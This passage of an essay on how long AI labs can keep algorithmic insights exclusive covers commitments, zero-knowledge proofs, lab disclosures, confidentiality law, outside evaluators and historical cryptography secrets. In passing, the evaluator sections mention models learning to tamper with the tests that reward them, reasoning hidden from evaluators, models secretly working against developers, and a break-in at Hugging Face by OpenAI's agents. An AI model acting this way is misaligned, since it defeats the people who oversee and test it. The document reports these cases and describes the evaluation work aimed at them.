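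These documents are much harder to guess than a one-line insight, because a competitor is very unlikely to reproduce a technical report word for word, with or without a random string. A lab would take a much bigger risk by hashing a single sentence about training the same way.

Anthropic later set up a public ledger for such hashes. Its *About this dashboard* lists what each hash covers, including the software's name, the flaw's location, a description and the steps for reproducing it. When the disclosure period ends, a reader can download the hashed text and check it against the hash. If Anthropic withdraws a finding, the entry stays on the ledger with a label, so the company can't quietly remove its mistakes.

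The ledger had 7,349 entries by 2 November 2026. Its dates are weaker evidence than its hashes, because Anthropic (2026) takes the "date committed" from its own records and warns that this can be earlier than the day it computed or first listed the hash. A sceptic should therefore go by the day the hash first appeared in public.

Evidence that the flaws are real has to come from elsewhere. Outside security firms reviewed 6,376 findings and confirmed 94.2 percent of them. Anthropic sent another 3,225 findings to the software's maintainers without that review.

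A hash also doesn't show that Anthropic was first. VulnCheck, a security company, counted 18 flaws on the ledger that had a patch before Anthropic reported them. VulnCheck also says that a company called AISLE had found and fixed another flaw, in the encryption software OpenSSL, well before Anthropic reported it.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

With a commitment, outsiders learn nothing about the hidden text until the lab opens it. A zero-knowledge proof lets the lab prove one fact about the text without ever opening it. Suppose a lab claims that it can colour a certain map with three colours so that no two neighbouring countries match. For a large map, finding such a colouring can be extremely hard. The lab can prove that it has one as follows:

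1. The lab shuffles the three colours at random, so that all the red countries might become blue, and publishes a separate commitment to each country's colour.
2. A checker picks any border on the map.
3. The lab opens the commitments for the two countries on that border, and the checker confirms that the colours differ.
4. They repeat all this many times, with a new shuffle and new commitments each time.

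In each round the checker sees only two different colours in random order, so even all the rounds together never reveal how the whole map is coloured. Each commitment needs its random string because otherwise the checker could hash the words "red", "green" and "blue" and read off every country's colour.

If the lab is lying, at least one border must separate two countries of the same colour. On a map with 20 borders, the checker has at least a 1 in 20 chance of picking such a border in each round. The lab's chance of passing 200 rounds is at most (19/20)²⁰⁰, or about 1 in 28,500.

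Oded Goldreich, Silvio Micali and Avi Wigderson devised this method in 1986, a year before the American government briefly imposed a secrecy order on related research. It works for much more than maps, because mathematicians can translate any puzzle whose solution a computer can check quickly into a problem of this kind. A lab can therefore use it to prove that it knows a secret input for which a public program gives a stated result.

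Modern systems also replace the back-and-forth with a single proof that anybody can check later. Trail of Bits' *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) gives the example of a program that adds two secret numbers and publishes their sum, 5. A reader can confirm that the program ran correctly but can't tell whether the numbers were 2 and 3 or 1 and 4.

An AI lab could in principle prove that it has a training method which, on a public dataset, produces a model with a stated score after a stated number of operations. Because the proof has to account for every operation, producing it takes a lot of computation, so a small experiment is more realistic than a full training run. A secret "training method" might also contain a finished model and copy it out, which would satisfy the statement with hardly any training. The lab could rule this out by limiting the method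 to a page of code. It could not prove that the method will work on next year's models or that no competitor has it, because no program can check either claim.

### Google's hidden quantum circuits

Google tried this approach in March 2026. In *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly*, Babbush and Neven (2026) announced a more efficient way for a future quantum computer to break the elliptic curve cryptography that protects Bitcoin and many other systems. They estimated that it would need fewer than 500,000 physical qubits (the basic units of a quantum computer's memory), about a twentieth of earlier estimates. They wanted to persuade the owners of these systems to switch to safer cryptography without giving attackers instructions. They also thought that an unsupported estimate could damage confidence in a currency, so they needed to offer some evidence.

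They withheld their circuits, the lists of operations the quantum computer would carry out, and published zero-knowledge proofs about them. Each proof took a circuit as its secret input. A public program ran the circuit on 9,024 random inputs and checked that it correctly added two points on the curve, a step the full attack repeats many times. The program also counted the circuit's error-corrected qubits and its Toffoli gates, operations that largely determine how long the attack takes.

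The proofs therefore covered one step of the attack, but not the claim that 500,000 physical qubits would be enough to finish the attack in minutes. That claim rests on assumptions about future hardware, which readers had to judge for themselves.

About two weeks later Keegan Ryan, a researcher at the security company Trail of Bits, produced a false proof that passed Google's checks. He exploited two mistakes in the public program rather than breaking the cryptography. The program accepted operations with invalid codes, some of which acted as Toffoli gates without being counted. It also let his circuit erase information in a way that a quantum computer can't. According to his proof, the circuit used no Toffoli gates, but it really used about 6 million, and nobody could have detected the error from the proof alone.

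Google fixed the program, and its paper, *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (2026), thanks Ryan for finding the bug. Trail of Bits says Google's scientific claims still hold. Ryan could find the mistakes only because Google had published the program in full.

The circuits stayed secret for about two months. On 1 June André Schrottenloher, a researcher at the French institute Inria, published circuits that need similar resources. The table combines figures from Trail of Bits with those in Ivezic (2026), *Google’s Secret Quantum Circuits for Breaking ECC Reproduced and Improved*.

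| Circuit for one point addition | Qubits | Toffoli gates |
|---|---|---|
| Google, fewest qubits | 1,175 | 2.7 million |
| Google, fewest gates | 1,425 | 2.1 million |
| Trail of Bits, false proof | 1,164 | 0 claimed, about 6 million used |
| Schrottenloher, fewest qubits | 1,192 | 2.4 million |
| Schrottenloher, fewest gates | 1,446 | 1.9 million |

Craig Gidney, who had found Google's improvement, wasn't surprised. He explained in *The French have the Quantum Circuits* (2026) that his team had described the main trick four months before the announcement, in a paper on a different quantum algorithm. Schrottenloher read the team's earlier papers and worked out the rest.

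Gidney now thinks his team should simply have published the circuits. Announcing a secret solution drew many more people to the problem, and somebody began organising a public competition to solve it. Knowing only that a solution exists can also help others find it, as in the earlier example of the 40 approaches. His third objection was that criminals and governments can learn from a zero-knowledge proof exactly whom to threaten for the details.

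The earlier paper makes this a poor test of how long such a secret can last. A lab that had published none of the ingredients might have kept the circuits secret longer. But Gidney didn't expect the secret to last long even without that paper, and most labs have many publications for competitors to search.

### OpenAI's 722 mathematics manuscripts

In mathematics, a lab can publish a result while keeping the method that produced it secret. Readers can check a proof without knowing who or what wrote it, so OpenAI could use proofs to show what an unreleased model could do without explaining how it had built the model.

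In September 2026 OpenAI said that its model had solved more than 100 long-standing problems, but it didn't say which ones, and mathematicians complained that they had nothing to check. On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 groups of results. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, the company had given the model about 4,000 problems and released the results it considered significant.

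Outsiders could read every argument. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that they could also run a version of about 42 percent of the main results in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step of a proof. Someone still has to confirm that the Lean version matches the paper. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean code and the written paper didn't contain the same proof in OpenAI's earlier solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations for fluid flow. Hansen thinks the code solves the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

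Outsiders couldn't check how the model had produced the results. OpenAI didn't name the model or publish its prompts. It gave only an average for the computing power used per result, equivalent to about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. It said nearly every paper came from one prompt to one AI agent. In Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland advises treating such claims as unverified until other people can use the model and repeat the work.

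Sutherland also wanted a list of the problems that the model had failed to solve. OpenAI did give the number it had tried. When it released ten earlier results, it gave a cost of under 2,000 dollars for each solved problem but not the number of failures (Willison, 2026). Dividing 372 by 4,000 still doesn't give a success rate, because one group can contain several results and OpenAI chose which to publish.

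The first corrections came within a day. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because one contained a sign error and the other two relied on it. It also revised 14 others. Accounts differ on who found the error. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts, while Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI says it found the problems in an internal audit. Sutherland expects most of the papers to be correct or fixable but thinks some contain errors, possibly serious ones. The risk is greatest in the papers without a Lean version, which mathematicians have to check by hand.

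Even before those checks, competitors knew that a model could solve research problems in many areas of mathematics, and roughly how much computing power each solution took.

On 26 October OpenAI went back to withholding a result itself. It announced that its model had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind particle physics, but didn't release the 1,147-page proof. It gave the proof to five physicists, who want to be convinced it is correct before they publish it. The day before, an independent group of mathematicians that advises AI companies had warned the companies against choosing who sees results first. According to SMARTmania's *Umělá inteligence prý vyvrátila klíčovou hypotézu z roku 1999*, the group thought this gave people unequal access and let companies use the experts' reputations.

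OpenAI could publish a cryptographic commitment to the 1,147 pages, but that would only prove that they existed by that date. If it had a complete Lean version of the proof, it could in principle prove in zero knowledge that Lean accepts that version, because Lean is a public program and the proof would be the secret input. Mathematicians could then be confident that the formal theorem was true, but they would learn nothing about the argument.

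## Collaborators, outside evaluators and departing staff

In March 1539 the Italian mathematician Niccolò Tartaglia told a rival, Girolamo Cardano, how to solve a type of cubic equation. By Tartaglia's account, which is the main record of the meeting, Cardano first swore on the Gospels that he would never publish the method and would write it down only in cipher, so that nobody could read it after Cardano's death.

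The method was short enough for Tartaglia to pass on as a poem. It solves x³ + px = q by finding two numbers u and v whose difference is q and whose product is (p/3)³, which gives x = ∛u − ∛v. For x³ + 6x = 20, the two numbers are about 20.39 and 0.39, their cube roots are about 2.73 and 0.73, and x is 2.

Mathematicians then competed in public contests for money and teaching posts, so a secret method was valuable. Scipione del Ferro of Bologna found this one first and taught it to a student, Antonio Maria Fior, before dying in 1526. In 1535 Fior challenged Tartaglia to a contest and set him thirty equations of this kind, and Tartaglia worked out the method himself.

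Cardano kept quiet for years. His assistant, Lodovico Ferrari, discovered how to solve equations containing x⁴, but his solution relied on the secret method for cubics, so he couldn't publish it either. In 1543 the two men went to Bologna, where del Ferro's son-in-law showed them del Ferro's notebook. Cardano decided he was free to publish what del Ferro had found. His *Ars Magna* (1545) contains the method and credits both del Ferro and Tartaglia. Tartaglia accused him of breaking his oath.

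Tartaglia's secret depended on people who had promised him nothing. Del Ferro's family could show the notebook to any visitor, and Fior could have taught the method to other students. Cardano and Ferrari got no credit for their own work as long as Cardano kept his promise to Tartaglia. An AI lab is in a similar position if a collaborator promises to keep a method secret and two competitors already have it. The collaborator has to stay silent while others use the method, and has a growing incentive to look for a second source.

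### Choosing and briefing people

Labs often have to share secrets with outsiders, such as research partners and organisations that test their models. METR, a nonprofit that assesses what AI models can do and how they might misbehave, receives secrets from several competing labs. Its *How we protect confidential information* (2026) explains how METR handles them.

METR checks candidates' backgrounds and references before hiring them. New employees then practise answering awkward questions in individual training. METR sorts information into six levels, from public to restricted within the organisation. When a lab lends METR an unreleased model, the team invents an animal codename, such as "playful-panda". Staff then talk about the "playful-panda lab", even when both speakers know which company they mean. Only researchers working on that model can see its answers.

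Staff also learn which harmless-looking actions give something away. If an employee says that METR has no access to a certain model, the listener can narrow down which one it does have. A lab researcher who rules out wrong guesses gives away information in the same way. Calendar entries can appear on a screen outside a meeting room, and bets on a public prediction market can reveal inside knowledge.

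Even with such rules, a lab that shares a secret gives thieves another place to steal it from. In March 2026, attackers stole a key from METR and used it to run public AI models at METR's expense. In May, other attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection METR had accidentally exposed. METR (2026) reports that this attempt failed, but it considered both incidents near misses and spent more on security afterwards.

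### What they sign

A nondisclosure agreement turns a promise like Cardano's into a contract. It usually specifies what information is confidential, what the recipient may use it for and when the duty ends. Most agreements exempt information that is already public or that the recipient already knew, lawfully receives from someone else or develops independently. Under a modern agreement, Cardano could probably have published what he found in del Ferro's notebook.

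The exceptions can lead to arguments about who knew what and when. A collaborator can prepare by publishing a commitment to their own unpublished ideas before the first meeting.

Employees usually sign a general agreement when they join, covering everything the company treats as confidential. Years later they may not remember it or know whether a particular training trick counts. A separate agreement for each project, which RAND recommends for compartments, reminds people of their duty when they learn the secret and helps the lab show a court that it took reasonable steps to protect it. But an agreement that described the secret precisely would be worth stealing, so the lab can identify the project by codename and keep the description in the restricted access record.

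Researchers also share ideas without signing an agreement. *Don’t Share Information Exfohazardous on Others’ AI-Risk Models* proposes that listeners shouldn't pass on an idea if the person who told them thinks it would be dangerous for many people to know, even if the listeners find that fear absurd. Alignment researchers disagree about which ideas are dangerous, and nobody knows who is right. If all listeners follow their own judgement, an idea gets out as soon as it reaches one person who thinks it harmless. Researchers who expect this will confide only in people who agree with them, and will hear fewer objections to their ideas.

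The proposal makes an exception for people who already knew the idea or later discover it themselves. Without this exception, a stranger could stop you talking about birds by telling you that birds are a dangerous secret. But someone who has been told the idea may be led towards it in their own research by what they heard, and believe they found it alone. A commenter suggested a stricter test, that people who are told an idea should keep quiet until the date they would otherwise have learned it. Under this test, Cardano would have had to work out when he would have seen del Ferro's notebook if Tartaglia had refused to talk to him, which nobody can know.

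### What departing researchers remember

When a researcher resigns, the lab can take back the laptop and close the accounts. *Protecting Trade Secrets in the AI Sector*, by Fenwick lawyers Counihan, Damm and Solowiejczyk, also recommends checking security logs, requiring a sworn statement on departure, and watching important employees more closely if they are interviewing elsewhere or selling their shares. These measures can catch someone who copies files, but they can't stop a researcher from leaving with what they remember.

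Some agreements between companies include a "residuals clause", which lets the recipient use whatever its staff retain in unaided memory. Such a clause may be tolerable for a code repository, but a lab that signs one before revealing a one-line insight has practically given the insight away.

Researchers also remember which approaches failed. If the competitor in the earlier example hires someone who knows that 36 of the 40 approaches don't work, its expected search shrinks from 41 researcher-months to 5. The new hire can propose other experiments without revealing what failed. American trade-secret law can protect knowledge of failures, but a former employer would struggle to prove that someone had used that knowledge.

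A lab could avoid the problem by using non-compete agreements to stop researchers from joining competitors for a fixed period, but California has refused to enforce most of these agreements since 1872. OpenAI and Anthropic are both based in San Francisco, so a researcher can move directly from one to the other, though the duty to keep secrets continues. The legal scholar Ronald Gilson argued in 1999 that this freedom helped Silicon Valley overtake the technology companies around Boston, because engineers carried know-how from firm to firm. The two regions also differed in other ways, so we can't tell from the comparison how much the law contributed.

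English courts will enforce a non-compete if it is no wider than the employer reasonably needs. Business Insider reported in April 2025, citing former employees, that Google DeepMind used non-competes for some staff in Britain. Some had to wait six months before joining a competitor, and some senior researchers had to wait a year, while DeepMind kept paying them. Google said it used non-competes selectively.

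The formula from the first section gives a rough idea of what the wait achieves. If algorithms improve threefold a year (g = 3), a rival becomes 1.7 times more efficient in six months and three times more efficient in a year without the newcomer's help. An insight that doubles effective compute gives a lead of 7.6 months, so a year's wait gives the rival enough time to catch up, though it may still gain something from the insight when the researcher arrives. An insight as large as the transformer gave a lead of about four years at 2017 compute levels, so a year's wait would leave about three years of that lead unprotected.

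If a departing employee has no non-compete, the employer may argue that the new job will make disclosure inevitable. In 1995 a federal appeals court in Chicago upheld an order that kept William Redmond, a former PepsiCo manager, out of a job at Quaker Oats for about five months. The court accepted that he couldn't plan marketing for Quaker's drinks without relying on what he knew of PepsiCo's plans. It also distrusted him because he hadn't been honest with PepsiCo about the job.

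A California appeals court rejected this doctrine in 2002, reasoning that it imposes a non-compete the employee never agreed to. Under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, a judge can put conditions on a person's new job based on evidence that they threaten to misuse a secret, but not merely because of what they know.

PepsiCo's argument fits AI research fairly well. Someone who knows a better way to train a model can hardly choose a worse one on purpose, and shorter insights are harder to set aside. But nearly every experienced researcher at a leading lab has knowledge like this, so a court that accepted the argument would stop most of them from changing employers, whether or not they intended to reveal anything.

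### Copied files in court

In the best-known criminal case about AI secrets, Google software engineer Linwei Ding uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential files to his personal cloud account between May 2022 and April 2023. The files covered Google's AI chips, its networking hardware and the software that makes thousands of chips work together. In January 2026 a jury convicted him on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, according to Help Net Security's *Ex-Google engineer found guilty of stealing AI secrets* (2026).

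In August the judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out the espionage convictions but let the trade-secret convictions stand. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes his ruling that there was insufficient evidence that Ding, while taking the files, knew or intended that this would benefit the Chinese government. On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports that Chhabria thought the standard range of zero to six months was too low for the seriousness of the theft.

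Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. In October the US government sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to him, as Hess (2026) reported in *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*. The sanctions don't restore the espionage convictions.

Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, has had less success in the civil courts. In August 2025 it sued a former engineer, Xuechen Li, and a month later it sued OpenAI, alleging that eight former employees had taken source code for xAI's chatbot, Grok, and other confidential information when they left for OpenAI. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the case against OpenAI in February 2026 but let xAI revise it. Qazinform's *Federal judge dismisses xAI lawsuit against OpenAI over alleged trade secret theft* quotes her objection: "Notably absent are allegations about the conduct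 of OpenAI itself."

She dismissed the revised version on 15 June, and xAI can't file it again. Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI* explains that xAI still hadn't plausibly alleged that OpenAI knowingly obtained or used its confidential information. The case never reached the stage of proof, although some news reports said xAI had failed to prove it. A judge considering such a dismissal assumes the plaintiff's factual claims are true and asks whether they would amount to a violation. Lin's ruling therefore doesn't establish whether the employees took anything, and it didn't decide xAI's separate suit against Li.

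A former employer therefore has to connect the new employer to the theft. Counihan and his colleagues advise companies to have recruits from competitors certify that they are bringing no confidential material. The certification also gives the hiring company evidence of its good conduct.

Both disputes concern material that people copied or allegedly copied. Ideas that people remember leave no upload records like Ding's, so the lack of convictions over them is poor evidence that such leaks are rare.

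### What an evaluator needs to know

Evaluators differ from most collaborators because their work may require them to publish what a lab would rather hide. In September 2026 Dario Amodei promised that independent evaluators would work inside Anthropic with access comparable to an employee's. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, soon made the same promise for his company.

Anthropic prefers to let evaluators study some information privately and publish their conclusions, rather than publish the information itself. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some of this information would help malicious actors, and some, such as details of compute and training, is commercially sensitive.

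Outside evaluators may need to know a good deal about how a model was trained. If a lab rewards a model for passing tests, for example, the model may learn to tamper with the tests, and an evaluator can't rule this out without seeing how the rewards worked. A competitor would want much of the same information. The lab could offer a summary, as the fictional ALPINE team did for Dr. Chen, but an evaluator has to check whether it is accurate.

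Other secrets matter less to evaluators. A setting that makes training cheaper, for example, usually reveals little about whether the model deceives people. But if a new architecture let a model do more of its reasoning without writing it down, evaluators who read its written reasoning would miss more, and they might not know it unless the lab told them about the design.

*Take SCIFs, it's dangerous to go alone* suggests letting auditors examine models in secure reading rooms, similar to the shielded rooms at RAND's highest security level. Such rooms protect a model's weights much better than a one-line insight, because a visitor can memorise the insight.

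### What the labs have allowed so far

The promised access soon led to disputes over control. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people who said that, as of 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control over evaluators' reports. The labs feared that evaluators would take secrets to competitors. One of the two people said that proposals included having lab employees watch evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working inside two labs at once. Anthropic said that the description didn't fit all of its discussions, and that its previous evaluators had controlled their own conclusions. OpenAI said it redacts confidential information but wasn't seeking approval over whole reports.

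On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees had office space, company computers and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require redactions in narrow categories. METR can object to a redaction in public without revealing what it covers.

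Anthropic withholds its models' architecture from evaluators because they may also work for other companies, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. Anthropic says it generally tries to share architectural details, after an internal review, if an assessment really needs them. The six evaluators can't share what they learn, even with METR colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects.

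Sharing an insight with outside evaluators adds more to the risk of a leak when few employees know it. At the earlier illustrative rate of 1 percent per person, telling six evaluators raises the yearly chance of a leak from 9.6 to 14.9 percent if 10 employees know the insight, but only from 63.4 to 65.5 percent if 100 do. The labs might reply that evaluators are riskier than employees because they also visit competitors, but the case for withholding an idea from them is still weaker when most of a lab's engineers already know it.

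OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on 16 November. The table compares two of them with two of Anthropic's.

| Evaluator and lab | What it examines | Main limits | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | No customer data, privileged information or architecture | Its findings, with narrow redactions |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | One chapter of a risk report, on chemical and biological weapons | Narrow scope | Only what Anthropic approves |
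| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months | Two reports, with redactions of confidential information |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks | Nothing about models used only inside OpenAI |

Apollo also can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. METR's first OpenAI assessment covers misbehaviour in a single large training run. The fourth evaluator, Goodfire, will study what happens inside models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

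In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of evaluators but argued that the terms give them far less access than employees have. The projects are short, the evaluators can't read OpenAI's internal chat and can talk only to certain staff, and none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. OpenAI calls these initial assessments and plans a longer one with Transluce in early 2027.

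Evaluators may hold back even when a lab has no veto. METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, investigated the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. They planned two days at OpenAI but needed six, and got a more complete set of transcripts only on their last visit. OpenAI redacted nonpublic information from their report. The evaluators stood by their findings but told readers that their decisions about drafting and redaction had been influenced by the risk of discouraging labs from inviting evaluators in after future incidents.

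METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that no redacted information was important to its conclusions unless otherwise noted. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement of how much the redactions matter, rather than each lab's. A redaction can still hint at what a lab values, but it reveals less if the lab fixes the categories for redaction in advance, as Anthropic did.

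### Employees who want to warn outsiders

Employees sometimes know about dangers that evaluators haven't been told to look for, but staff leaving OpenAI risked losing money if they talked about them. In May 2024 Vox reported that the company asked departing staff to sign an agreement never to criticise it or mention that the agreement existed, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused to sign and said the shares were worth about 85 percent of his family's wealth.

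Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's earned shares and that he was embarrassed by the clause. OpenAI dropped the requirement and released most former employees from their promises not to criticise it.

A departing employee's promise not to criticize the company does little to protect an algorithmic insight. A criticism such as "OpenAI tests its models too quickly" reveals no training method, and an ordinary nondisclosure agreement already covers those methods. In June 2024 thirteen current and former employees of AI companies, most of them from OpenAI, published an open letter asking for the right to warn the public about risks. They accepted that companies could protect trade secrets while allowing such warnings.

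The labs have a stronger case for keeping technical details confidential. An employee who publishes a training recipe to prove that a lab is careless gives it to every other lab, including more careless ones. The employee may also have seen only part of the evidence. Reporting privately to a regulator keeps the recipe from other labs and lets the regulator investigate before the accusation becomes public.

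The Defend Trade Secrets Act, a US law, protects people who reveal a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of law. This protection may not cover someone who reports a dangerous training run, because the run may be legal.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, covers some of these cases. It protects employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents when they report a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety arising from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over a billion dollars in damage in a single incident. Companies can't use contracts to prevent these reports or punish employees for making them. Large developers must also provide an anonymous way to report concerns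 internally.

SB 53 also requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, but they can redact trade secrets. They must describe the kind of information they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it, and keep the unredacted text for five years. Each company initially decides what counts as a secret, so a reader can't tell whether a redaction hides a valuable method or an embarrassing weakness.

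Employees have much less protection if they take their concerns to an evaluator. SB 53 covers reports to the state's attorney general, federal authorities, and company managers or certain colleagues, but not reports to outside evaluators. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on accessing and handling sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed for how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak to outsiders, which could leave evaluators with less information even if OpenAI was right to dismiss all three.

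## How long withheld insights stay exclusive

An insight can stay secret long after it has stopped being exclusive, because a competitor that finds the same method may also keep quiet.

### Four ways an advantage ends

A lab can lose exclusive use of an insight through theft, careless talk, an employee who joins a competitor, a product that lets outsiders infer the method, or independent discovery. Compartments limit what a thief or careless employee can expose, non-competes delay employees' moves to competitors, and a lab can restrict what its products reveal, but none of these measures stops a competitor's researchers from having the same idea.

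Independent discovery therefore limits how much time secrecy can buy. Suppose competitors would take two years on average to find an insight themselves, a rate of 0.5 a year, and the other three routes together have a rate of 1 a year. If the rates are constant and the routes are independent, the average time until the advantage ends is:

1 / (0.5 + 1) = 0.67 years, or 8 months

If the lab halves the rate of the other three routes, the average rises to 12 months, and if it blocks them completely, the average rises to 24 months, the maximum. These rates are invented, and the real ones vary widely. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think some insights give an advantage for only weeks and others for years.

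Secrecy can still slow independent discovery indirectly. Competitors search more slowly if the lab has published none of the steps leading to the insight, and they may not search at all if they don't know there is anything to find. Two cases from cryptography show how much the period of exclusivity can vary even when nothing is known to have leaked.

### Public-key cryptography at GCHQ

Until the 1970s, people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key. In the 1960s, the British armed forces needed so many keys that they were hard to manage. James Ellis worked on codes at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. He recalled in *The history of Non-Secret Encryption* that everyone, including him, had thought it obvious that secure communication required a shared secret.

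He changed his mind after reading a wartime report from the Bell Telephone company. It suggested that the person receiving a call could add noise to the line while the other person spoke, then subtract that noise. An eavesdropper would hear only the mixture. The two people needed no shared secret because the recipient took part in hiding the message.

Ellis wondered in bed one night whether written messages could work the same way, and he proved within a few minutes that they could. He wrote up the proof inside GCHQ in January 1970. It relied on tables of numbers far too large for anyone to build, so it showed that the idea was possible but not how to use it.

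Ellis wasn't strong in number theory and left colleagues to find a practical method. Clifford Cocks found one in November 1973. The recipient secretly chooses two prime numbers, such as 3 and 5, and announces only their product, 15. To send the number 2, the sender raises it to the power of 15, divides the result by 15 and sends the remainder, 8.

The recipient can undo this by raising 8 to the power of 7 and dividing by 15, which leaves a remainder of 2. The 7 is calculated from the two primes, so that 7 × 15 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by (3 − 1) × (5 − 1). An eavesdropper sees 15 and 8 but needs the primes to find the 7. Splitting 15 into 3 and 5 is easy, but nobody knows a practical way for an ordinary computer to split the product of two well-chosen primes hundreds of digits long.

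Another colleague, Malcolm Williamson, described a different method in January 1974. He later devised a simple way for two people to agree on a secret key over a public line, which he wrote up in August 1976, well after he thought of it.

By then Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, working in the United States, had publicly proposed the general idea, about six years after Ellis's proof. That November they published a key-agreement method almost identical to Williamson's. In April 1977 Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman described the method now called RSA, which includes Cocks's as a special case. GCHQ had kept Cocks's version to itself for less than three and a half years.

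Diffie and Hellman didn't know about the British work, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Whitfield Diffie*. GCHQ publicly acknowledged it only in December 1997, when it began releasing six papers written between 1970 and 1987. Times Higher Education's *Going to war over prime numbers* reports that Diffie accepted the claim that the two groups had invented the methods independently. For the last 20 years of secrecy, any foreign government could read about the same methods in academic journals.

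The open researchers also went further. In *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption*, Schneier argues that digital signatures, which let anyone check who wrote a message, didn't occur to the British because military users had different problems from businesses. He also says the British didn't see their idea as a way to manage keys, but this is harder to accept because Ellis's account begins with that problem.

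Early rediscovery was likely. Businesses were starting to need encryption, which gave outsiders a reason to work on the problem. The mathematics was old and public, and the idea was simple. Ellis described Williamson's key-agreement method as an idea that is obvious once somebody else has thought of it.

### The attack that IBM kept quiet

IBM kept a different insight secret for about 16 years, even though it was built into a cipher that anyone could study. IBM developed the cipher after a bank asked it in the early 1970s to protect messages between cash machines and the bank's central computer. In 1977 the cipher became a US national standard, the Data Encryption Standard (DES). The government published the whole procedure but not the reasons for its design.

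Coppersmith, one of the designers, gave those reasons 17 years later in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (1994). He explained that by 1974 his team knew of a powerful way to break ciphers, now called differential cryptanalysis, and had designed DES to resist it. After discussions with the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence agency, the team kept the method secret because it worked against many ciphers and the United States would have lost an advantage over other countries if it had been published.

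The attack gets around the secret key by comparing two messages. DES mixes a key into a message by flipping the message's binary digits wherever the key has a 1. Suppose two pieces of message are 0110 and 0011, which differ in their second and fourth digits. The key 1010 turns them into 1100 and 1001, which still differ in the second and fourth digits. An attacker who doesn't know the key therefore still knows which digits differ.

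DES then replaces groups of digits using eight fixed tables and repeats the process for 16 rounds. The tables scramble the differences unevenly. For one input difference to the first table, 8 of the 32 possible pairs of inputs produce the same output difference, whereas an even spread across the 16 possible output differences would give 2 pairs each. An attacker can gradually work out the key by encrypting many pairs of messages and looking for a predicted pattern of differences.

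IBM's designers chose tables in which no more than 8 of the 32 pairs ever give the same result, and arranged the connections between rounds so that any pattern has to pass through many tables. Coppersmith calculated that a pattern passes through an average of at least 1.6 tables per round, or about 19 over the 12 rounds an attacker has to predict. A pattern has at most a 1 in 4 chance of surviving each table, so its chance of surviving 19 is at most (1/4)¹⁹, or about 1 in 275 billion.

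Adi Shamir, a co-inventor of RSA, and Eli Biham rediscovered the attack at the Weizmann Institute in Israel. *Differential Cryptanalysis of DES-like Cryptosystems* (Biham and Shamir, 1990) showed how to break an eight-round version of DES in a few minutes on a personal computer. Their later attack on all 16 rounds was impractical because it required the target's machine to encrypt about 160 trillion messages chosen by the attacker.

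Coppersmith helped design DES and had an interest in defending it. But the 1977 standard contains the tables, so anyone can check that they meet his criteria, and tables chosen without knowledge of the attack would be very unlikely to meet them all. The exact year, 1974, depends more on his word. He had already told Biham and Shamir shortly before their *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard* went to press.

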